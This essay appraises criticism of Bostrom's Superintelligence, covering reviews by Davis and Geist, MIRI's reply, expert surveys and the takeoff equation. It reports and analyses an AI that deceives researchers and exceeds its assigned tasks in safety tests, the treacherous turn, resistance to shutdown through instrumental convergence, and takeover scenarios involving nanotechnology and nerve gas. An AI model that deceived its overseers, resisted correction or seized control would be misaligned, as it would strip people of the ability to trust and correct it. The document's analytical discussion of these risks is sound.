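# The charge that Bostrom's Superintelligence is armchair philosophy detached from real AI

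## The book's argument and the charge that it lacks grounding

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He argues that people could build such a machine, that it might soon become powerful enough to impose its goals on the whole world, and that by default the outcome would probably be a catastrophe for humanity. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, including $1.5 million for a centre that Bostrom directed. Many other readers, including some software developers, replied that the book was armchair philosophy, a series of speculations with no basis in how people actually make AI.

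### The argument, step by step

Bostrom first argues that superintelligence is feasible, and describes several routes to it: artificial intelligence, the emulation of a human brain in software, genetic enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, and large networks of people and machines. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a favourable review for the journal *Futures*, notes that Bostrom thinks AI the most plausible of these. Software has large advantages over brains, since its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory and processing power. Having several routes also strengthens the case for feasibility, because if one fails, another may still succeed.

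The next step is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. At some point an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement makes it a better researcher. Bostrom writes the rate of growth as optimization power (the quality-weighted design effort going into the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). He also thinks the human range is narrow. The distance from a village idiot to Einstein may be smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence, so a machine could cross the human range quickly. If it does, the project that gets there first may gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough of a lead to get its way on a global scale. (His scenario for how a machine might use such a lead involves nanotechnology.)

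What the machine would do with that power depends on its goals, and Bostrom makes two claims about these. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage illustrates this with an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass, which would be odd in a person but involves no contradiction. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals make the same subgoals useful. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming smarter, better technology, and acquiring resources. Together, the two claims imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal becomes dangerous. In an example Bostrom had used since 2003, a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips has reason to stop anyone from switching it off and to turn all available matter, including people,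 into paperclips. It could do this without malice or a sudden awakening. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) also defends the concern by arguing that humanity's end would come as a side effect.

Most of the book is about why it is hard to solve the problem by giving the machine better goals. A machine that follows an instruction literally may satisfy it in a way nobody wanted. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom examines many proposed safeguards, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and finds most of the intuitive ones weaker than they look. Good behaviour during testing doesn't prove that an AI is safe either, because of what he calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well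 only while it is weak.

Some of the best early objections concerned the intelligence explosion, and Brundage collects three of them. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, looked for evidence that more effort on a technology speeds up its progress, and found surprisingly little. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has since become a leading advocate of caution about AI, suggested that machines might hit a wall of complexity that human intelligence may face too. None of these objections affects the book's claims about goals. Even if machine ability rose slowly and was widely shared, people would still have powerful systems whose goals they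 had failed to specify, although they would have more time to notice.

### What evidence Bostrom offers

The book opens with the history of AI and a survey of what programs could do at the time. Its passage on the board game Go is specific enough to check. Bostrom reports that as of 2012 the Zen programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur. They did so by combining machine learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. Such programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and he wrote that if that rate held, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

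It took about half that time. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the era, in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. DeepMind had added deep neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, not from rules written by hand) to the tree search, and progress no longer followed the old trend. Bostrom had looked at real programs, named their method and measured their progress, and he underestimated how fast they would improve. This single forecast about a board game is no evidence for an intelligence explosion, but it does weaken the claim that he never looked at the technology.

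Another of Bostrom's forecasts did worse. He thought that anyone who built an AI with an adult's grasp of natural language would in all likelihood already have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "a very short step" from it. Terence Eden, in *Book Review* (April 2026), counts this among the misses because chatbots now handle language well, yet Eden saw no leap to general intelligence and no acceleration of art or science. The second part of that criticism soon looked dated. By November, an academic AI researcher wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers were confident would stay out of AI's reach for long. The first part stands, because Bostrom expected fluent language to come last, and it came years before the other abilities.

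Bostrom also draws on real accidents, such as the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped send the US stock market into a sudden plunge and an automatic rule that suspended trading helped end it. He concludes that when events move too fast for human supervisors, the safety mechanism has to be in place beforehand. The inference is reasonable, though a trading halt is very different from a superintelligence.

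For timing he turned to experts. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. The invitation, which Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint, told recipients that the results were for the forthcoming book and urged even those who thought the exercise futile to answer. Fewer than a third did. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the median years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine:

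| Group | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Meetings on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| All | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most enthusiastic respondents had chosen to attend meetings on general AI, which is a reason for suspicion. But the most-cited authors gave the same middle date.

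Bostrom put limited weight on these numbers. He wrote that the medians gave too little probability to late dates. He concluded only that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and might come much sooner or much later, which made the topic "worth a closer look". He warned in the preface that the book probably contained many mistakes, and he wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". Brundage found the book "highly tentative and caveated", and thought this appropriate for such a young field.

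### The charge in readers' and reviewers' words

The caveats did not satisfy some people who write software. *Joseph's review of Superintelligence* on Goodreads drew a long argument, with comments from 2015 to at least 2024. Joseph says he follows the case for recursive self-improvement but finds it unconvincing, because nobody knows how it would work or has a usable measure of intelligence. One commenter says Bostrom "doesn't have a grasp on how software is actually designed and built", and adds that describing a thing as possible doesn't make it exist. Another compares the whole genre to medieval disputes about angels on the head of a pin.

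The defenders in the thread make two replies. One is that Bostrom never said the threat was near; on the last page he allows that an intelligence explosion could be decades away. The other is that gradual progress can cross a threshold and cause a sudden change, just as a yardstick pushed slowly off a table stays level until almost half of it hangs over the edge, and then a nudge tips it. On this view, an engineer's experience of gradual progress comes entirely from before the threshold. This is a fair reply to Joseph because it shows that his experience can't rule out a sudden change, but it gives no reason to expect one and no way to tell how near the threshold is.

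Dan Gordon's *Machine Smart* (2015), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the complaint more carefully. Gordon, who had worked in AI in the 1980s, calls the book "a serious argument" but says that how to get from the software of the day to a superintelligence is unknown, which tempts people to mystify the leap. Machine learning adjusts the weights in a statistical model in response to graded examples, and Gordon does not find this much like what minds do. He had watched demonstrations of IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and seen applications stuck in endless retraining. He allows that the answer might be "nothing but simple scale", but regards this as an old hope of the field that had not yet been fulfilled.

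Gordon then connects this gap to the problem of control. If nobody knows whether intelligence will come from scale, from something like drives, or from having a body, it is hard to see how anyone can design a way to control its motives. This seems to be the most damaging form of the charge, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence being impossible. On this view, Bostrom is giving advice about a machine whose construction he can't describe.

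Gordon's summary also makes stronger claims than the book does. He says Bostrom expects an AI to improve itself within "seconds or hours or days", and expects brain emulation to arrive before pure AI. Brundage, who cites page numbers, says Bostrom urges readers to take a fast or moderate takeoff seriously and favours AI as the route. Some of the certainty that critics found in the book came from retellings like Gordon's.

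Brundage criticized press articles that claimed to debunk the worry by listing what current AI could not do. He said they missed the point that safety research might need decades of lead time. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that the risks need no attention today, but had left the question of an intelligence explosion unsettled and offered few concrete policy proposals. Bostrom told an interviewer in 2015 that his ideas were gaining traction at major technology companies. More than a decade after publication, Eden still rated the book "Excellent", but complained about its footnotes, its long digressions on genetic enhancement and its excessive reliance on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Eden also called it naive of Bostrom to suggest that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinions whenever feasible.

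### The dispute over what experts think

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected in *MIT Technology Review* that Bostrom's main data on the arrival of human-level AI came from opinion surveys. He responded with a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the field's main professional society, had sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf that March, asking when we will achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. The headline of Etzioni's article was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

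The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their main point was that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took a distant date to mean safety. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. He and Dafoe observed that the same numbers would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Bostrom and Müller had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

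Dafoe and Russell are plainly right about how to read Etzioni's survey. Their own statistic is weaker evidence than it sounds, since only 29 of the 100 people surveyed responded. Etzioni's answer in November conceded little on substance. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and repeated that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data.

In the more important part of their reply, Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom's statement that "it is no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is close. They say the case rests on the danger of deploying an optimiser smarter than the people who specified its objectives, a problem the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated in 1960. This answers Etzioni's objection about dates. It also means that surveys can do little to support Bostrom, whose case then depends entirely on the reasoning that Joseph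 and Gordon had criticised.

Later surveys are much larger, and their results point to different conclusions because their questions differ. In 2023 Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to one question, on the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the company Hugging Face objects that the sample left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

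O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to the question itself, which they thought pushed researchers into forecasting and hid their uncertainty. Their survey, which they believe is the largest yet, has 4,260 usable responses. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, about 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a further group, listed as 4% in the table, worried about the alignment or control of advanced AI.

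These figures are compatible. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5%, which would be alarming for any other technology, and still name fraud or propaganda as the top worry. The London team also got usable answers from only about 4% of the 99,516 people it invited, and it collected them in June and July 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. A newer poll suggests that opinion has shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can want that without accepting any step of Bostrom's argument. Still, the surveys count against one commenter in the Goodreads thread, who had not met "any serious person in the field" who believed in strong AI (machines with general intelligence). Three quarters of Etzioni's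 own respondents expected superintelligence at some point.

### Four separate claims

"Armchair philosophy" covers several complaints, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

1. **"Intelligence" is too vague a quantity to reason from.** If mental ability is a bundle of separate skills, as Hanson held, then it is unclear what grows in an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Ernest Davis develops this objection.
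2. **Bostrom ignores how people build AI.** The Go passage shows that this is false if it means he never looked. The serious version is Gordon's: the reasoning about goals and control does not depend on any known method of building a machine, and may fit none. Edward Geist argues from the history of AI research that it doesn't.
3. **Nobody can test the claims.** Bostrom gives no date and no mechanism, and his defenders stress that he needs neither. That protects the argument from Etzioni's survey, and it invites the question of what observation could ever count against it. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, presses the point.
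4. **The book distracts from present harms.** O'Donovan and colleagues say so of existential risk in general, and want policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public. This is a claim about attention and money, and it could be correct even if Bostrom were right about everything else.

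## Ernest Davis's review: intelligence as one quantity, and teaching machines ethics

Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who has long worked on giving programs common sense. In October 2014 he wrote a short review of *Superintelligence*, titled *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in March 2015. He praised the first three chapters, on the possible routes to superintelligence, as the best survey of the material he had seen. He accepted that Bostrom knew the technology but rejected his conclusions, finding serious flaws in the rest of the book, on dangers and strategies.

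Davis objected first to treating intelligence as a single number that can grow almost without limit. He expected Bostrom to call this only a simplification, but thought the argument depends heavily on it, since without it there is much less reason to expect a quick move from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed and memory are real quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and they don't seem to explain why some people are cleverer than others. Davis also thought speed overrated, because if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do anything B can, given ten times as long.

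He also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over nature. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to people to be like that of people to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

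Davis also complained that Bostrom's superintelligence is close to omnipotent, able to outsmart eight billion people who don't want to be exterminated. Bostrom also expects such machines to solve the problems of philosophy, which Davis called "a hair less unlikely than the apocalyptic scenario". Finally, Davis thought Bostrom was wrong to treat intelligence as more or less easy to build and ethics as very hard to add.

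### The growth equation

The objection about a single number matters most for Bostrom's claim about speed. Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff, in which the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, from a moderate one (months or years) and a fast one (minutes to days). He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff likely. His reasoning uses this formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

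Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes Bostrom's equation as dI/dt = O/R and points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the terms. We can still solve it by making some assumptions, as in this illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that intelligence, I, starts at 1 and that the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power, O, is proportional to I, with a constant of 1 per year. The solution then depends only on what we assume about recalcitrance, R.

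- If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = I. Growth is exponential, and I reaches 2.72 after a year.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, so dI/dt = 1. Growth is linear, and I reaches 2.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt = I². The solution is 1/(1 − t), which passes every finite value before the year is over.

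| Time | Recalcitrance rises with I | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 11 months | 1.92 | 2.50 | 12.00 |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After three months, these systems would be too close to tell apart with a rough measure of intelligence. Small differences in the assumption can also change the outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the general case, in which the growth rate depends on the current level raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, a lower power gives slower growth, and a higher power makes the level infinite at a finite date. In the example's units, the level after ten years is about 1,000 with a power of 0.9, about 22,000 with a power of 1, and infinite with a power of 1.1. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how recalcitrance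 changes as a system improves, which he doesn't measure.

He does give reasons to expect it to be low, summarized in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post from the book's online reading group. One missing insight might arrive when everything else is in place. A project could buy more hardware, and a machine that had just reached human level could quickly read the whole internet. A commenter on the post objects that a system would probably use up such easy gains on its way to human level. That has turned out to be right about reading, since developers trained language models on much of the internet from the start. Another commenter calls the chapter's arguments "too qualitative" to show that anything unusual would happen.

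The example above also assumes that the system has passed what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point where it drives most of its own improvement. The reading-group post gives an example of how weak the feedback can be before then. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, the company saves about 0.05% of their working time.

Benthall thinks recalcitrance may well rise with intelligence, because a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. He is wrong that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom expects diminishing returns from drugs and public health, and eventually from brain emulation. For AI software, though, Bostrom says only that recalcitrance is hard to judge.

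To motivate the version with a blow-up, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says roughly matches Moore's law (the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip) combined with software advances. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the effort was far from constant, since by one leading estimate the research needed for each doubling grew about eighteenfold. Intelligence also did not keep pace with hardware. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

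Thorstad's own evidence has a similar weakness. He cites findings that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. But those ratings are logarithmic. Each fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds of winning, so linear progress in rating is exponential progress in odds. Nothing in the idea of intelligence determines which scale to use, so Davis's objection applies to sceptics of the intelligence explosion as much as to Bostrom.

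### MIRI's reply

In February 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, responded with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The response calls the review "one of the more substantive critiques" of the institute's assumptions, but argues that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes. Bostrom never says that intelligence can be infinite, that it brings omnipotence, or that building it is easy.

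Davis had partly guarded against this criticism with a footnote allowing for limits such as the finite size of the universe. An unaffiliated reader, in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, also thought that Davis didn't significantly misrepresent the book. But MIRI is right about omnipotence. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and a machine would need only a comparable advantage over humans.

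MIRI also pointed out that Bostrom calls his equations "intended for illustration only" and allows that one could describe ability with a many-dimensional profile. He writes that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. MIRI then restated the argument without the word "intelligence", borrowing a version from the philosopher David Chalmers. If people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build ones that program better still. If programming ability goes along with other reasoning abilities, those will grow as well.

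This shows that the argument doesn't need a single number, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about speed, because programming ability has its own recalcitrance. MIRI lists three separate questions: whether the improvements would accelerate or keep stalling, whether they would spread to other abilities, and whether the process would take decades, months or hours. It gives no measurements that would settle them. Thorstad adds that Chalmers supports the crucial step with a single comparison of Alan Turing to an average person, from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The early arrival of fluent language also favours Davis, since we would expect it if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills.

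MIRI defended rough concepts with a story about a Sumerian merchant who, shortly after the invention of writing, reasons "from his armchair" that writing will make society's knowledge grow faster and faster. The merchant is right even though "knowledge" is a vague quantity, so the story is a good answer to anyone who thinks vague quantities are useless. But he would have had no idea whether the acceleration would take ten years or five thousand, and the dispute about takeoff is over how long it will take.

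MIRI has the better argument on processing speed. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, which would be an enormous advantage in any contest. MIRI concedes that some discoveries depend on slow physical work, such as building a particle accelerator, so the argument is strongest for fields like mathematics and programming. MIRI also replies that we can learn little from elephants, because no animal has anything like the advantages that Bostrom lists for software. That seems correct, but it also weakens MIRI's own comparison with chimpanzees.

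### Understanding morality and following it

Bostrom wrote that any definition of a moral term must "bottom out" in the AI's programming language, and ultimately in machine operations and memory addresses. This reminded Davis of arguments from the 1960s that machines could never think because they only manipulate registers. Bostrom also compared the task to computer vision, a hard problem that he otherwise assumed AI researchers would solve. Davis believed that understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that could manipulate people would need that understanding anyway, and he couldn't see the technical difficulty in then getting it to follow human morality.

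Davis proposed that the designers choose "a collection of admirable people, now dead", whose biographies the AI has read on the web, and instruct it to do nothing that these people would mostly have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. Davis meant this as a minimum standard that would rule out exterminating or enslaving humanity. Bostrom wanted the machine to look for a better morality, but Davis opposed this because it might conclude that humans are vermin. He would have felt safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out its own.

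Davis also wanted every such machine to have an off switch that it could not block. The builders would hide a device inside it that cuts the power on a signal or sets off a small grenade. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control the power grid and nuclear weapons. He had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, although he expected they wouldn't affect any actual research in the foreseeable future.

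MIRI answered that a machine could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. This applies the orthogonality thesis to moral knowledge. Progress in ethics is also harder to check than progress in vision, and failing at ethics doesn't make a machine less powerful. MIRI thought an off switch would need to be combined with corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction. A hidden grenade does little to stop software that can run on other computers.

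MIRI then raised a dilemma for the proposal about admirable people, using Gandhi as the example. If programmers try it before they have an advanced AI, they must define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves, and will probably make mistakes. If they wait and ask the advanced AI to define them, they are relying on a machine they don't yet have grounds to trust.

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, show that there was a third possibility. They learned from text a usable idea of Gandhi and of what he would have condemned, long before anyone had built a superintelligence. Nobody had to define moral terms in memory addresses. Davis was right about this, and his remark about reading biographies on the web was close to how it happened. It is still unclear whether a system that can predict moral disapproval will act on that prediction.

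### Language models and the treacherous turn

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, took up this question after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 seemed to understand human values well, and he discussed whether people at MIRI should therefore think it easier to give AI those values. The usual answer was that understanding had never been the hard part. Barnett replied that models like GPT-4 also did what people asked, let people shut them down, and didn't pursue long-term goals unless trained to.

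Barnett thought this also undercut the treacherous turn. In Bostrom's central example, an AI behaves well because it is waiting until it is strong enough to strike. Barnett saw no sign that language models were doing this.

But Bostrom expected good behaviour from weak systems. In his scenario, AI becomes safer for years as it becomes smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer, a lesson "based on science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing". Eventually, further gains in intelligence make AI more dangerous. He also described an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives excellent service without pretending, but it later becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

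One of Barnett's critics thought GPT-4 might be in a similar position, not plotting against anyone but with slightly wrong values that would show only if it became much more capable. The critic also argued that these models were barely agents, and that the trouble would start when AI could work alone towards ambitious goals. Barnett accepted that alignment might become very hard at some level of ability. He asked only that people count the models' good behaviour as some evidence that the problem was easier than they had thought.

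That request is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because both a safe future and Bostrom's scenario would begin with obedient systems. Barnett's prediction is more useful. He expected models to become much more agentic over the next few years while remaining about as willing to accept correction.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against Davis. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In September, Reuters reported, it shelved the release after alignment tests. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's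 standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

It is very unlikely that this model failed because it didn't know that people disapprove of deception, so the case supports MIRI's distinction between understanding morality and following it. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved badly in testing and its makers stopped it, so this wasn't the treacherous turn Bostrom describes, in which an AI behaves well in testing and turns on people when they can no longer stop it. His worry is closer to the finding that models sometimes act differently when they believe they are being tested, which makes a passed test less reassuring.

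### The Riemann hypothesis

Bostrom and Davis both discuss a machine whose goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. To find a proof, the machine turns the earth and then the galaxy into computing hardware. The idea is older than the book, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, suggests that it may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Davis advised never giving a program unlimited permission to use up the world's resources, whatever its goal.

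In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and no such disaster followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who worked with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the result.

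This doesn't test Bostrom's scenario, which concerns a superintelligence with an open-ended goal and enough power to take whatever it wants. Claude had no decisive advantage over humanity, and it was working with a person on a task that ended once Lean accepted the proof. A maximizer might not stop there, since it could always use more resources to become slightly more certain of the proof. Davis mentions a similar case from Bostrom, in which an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips makes them and then exhausts the universe checking its count.

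The proof does refute a cruder reading of the example, that any machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be the runaway kind. It also shows that people can follow Davis's advice and still get the theorem proved, though it doesn't guarantee that every developer will follow that advice.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, regards the proof as a warning. He argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. One theorem can't establish that claim about recalcitrance. Still, a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035, so they had badly overestimated how hard this problem would be for a machine.

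## Edward Geist's review: the objection from the history of AI

Davis accepted that Bostrom knew the technology, but Edward Geist, a historian then working on nuclear security at Stanford University, did not. In his July 2015 review for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015), he wrote that "Engineering realities rarely enter into Bostrom's analysis". He thought the book offered "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist".

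Geist thought technical obstacles would not prevent human-level AI but would stop an unstoppable superintelligence from suddenly emerging. He argued that AI researchers had discovered these obstacles through decades of failure. One obstacle, which Bostrom concedes in the book, is that no physical computer could run a perfect Bayesian agent, a reasoner that makes the best possible use of all its evidence. Geist found Bostrom's superintelligences uncomfortably close to this ideal. This objection is less interesting than his historical cases. It is weak because people fall very far short of the ideal, so a machine could reason much better than they do and still be nowhere near it.

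### The General Problem Solver and EURISKO

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell developed the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The user gave it a starting state, a goal and a set of rules, and the program searched for steps that would reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. With enough computing power, it could solve any problem fully specified in symbols, such as a logic puzzle or a geometry proof. Simon and Newell hoped that a few such powerful inference methods would produce machines more intelligent than people. They also tried to make the program improve itself, which Geist thinks was almost certainly the first such attempt.

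The program turned out to be bad at practical problems, most of which are hard because nobody has fully specified them. In 1976 Drew McDermott of Yale called it "a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles".

Simon and Newell had also predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both predictions came true about 30 years late, chess in the late 1990s and the theorem in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The episode is good evidence that AI's founders were overconfident about dates, but not that what they predicted was impossible.

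Geist's other case is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own concepts, including its rules for finding new rules. Lenat entered it in a wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. He had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed in the rules, and EURISKO tested different fleets in simulated battles. At the 1981 national tournament, experienced players laughed at its odd assortment of ships, but it beat them all. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy.

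Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit. Most of EURISKO's original ideas were stupid, and it could identify a pointless one only by testing it exhaustively, so Lenat had to weed them out. The program also sometimes damaged its control structure when it modified itself, and he eventually limited its ability to make such changes.

Geist concludes from this history that knowledge matters more than clever inference, that reasoning becomes intractable as knowledge accumulates, that invention takes repeated trial and failure, and that the goals of a self-modifying system will drift. He passes over the fact that EURISKO won by finding loopholes, strategies that the rules rewarded but the rule writers hadn't imagined. This is a small, harmless instance of what Bostrom feared from a machine that takes its goal literally.

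### Knowledge and intractability

By the 1970s, researchers had decided that the choice of inference method made little difference. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford wrote that "the power resides in the knowledge". If so, a machine can't become superintelligent just by improving its reasoning. Geist thought Bostrom had missed this, and quoted Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might deduce much about the world from logic, a preference for simple explanations and a few facts about its own existence.

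Geist was largely right about the importance of knowledge. Language models became capable by absorbing an enormous amount of text, and Maciej Cegłowski, the subject of the next section, makes a similar point about modern AI and data. But the need for knowledge is less of an obstacle than Geist thought, because a great deal of what humans know was already in a form that machines could read.

Geist also argued that more knowledge would not help much. By the end of the 1980s, mathematicians had shown that even very simple languages for representing knowledge were intractable, meaning that a simple query would take exponential time in the worst case. If a query over *n* facts takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 100 facts, and each additional fact would double the time. Geist quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's director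 of research: "No amount of knowledge can solve an intractable problem in the worst case."

The result is correct, but it concerns the worst case, and Geist needed a claim about the problems a machine would actually meet. A method may take forever on specially awkward inputs and be quick on nearly all others. It may also give an answer that is only probably right. People do this all the time, and Geist himself writes that humans resort to fallible heuristics. The theorem applies to human brains as much as to computers. Geist accepts that machines can reach the human level despite it, and it doesn't imply a limit just above that level.

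Geist allowed that neural networks could store knowledge very efficiently, but thought they faced the same trade-off between how much a system can express and how fast it can reason. He was partly right, since a language model can answer in seconds but its answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. However, the time it takes depends mainly on the size of the network and the length of the text, and it doesn't search through everything it has learned one fact at a time. Geist also observed that neural networks had yet to match the reasoning of symbolic programs such as EURISKO, which was reasonable in 2015 but is now badly out of date.

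### Protein folding and the need for experiments

Geist was most annoyed by an AI takeover scenario that Bostrom had borrowed from Yudkowsky. In it, the AI solves the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It orders proteins by mail and persuades a gullible human to mix them, producing a primitive nanosystem that takes instructions from a speaker attached to the beaker. The AI uses this system to build better nanotechnology, until at a chosen moment tiny factories all over the world release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Geist replied that genius cannot substitute for hard work and countless failures. Even an AI smarter than any human, he wrote, "could never escape the tedium" of repeated research and development.

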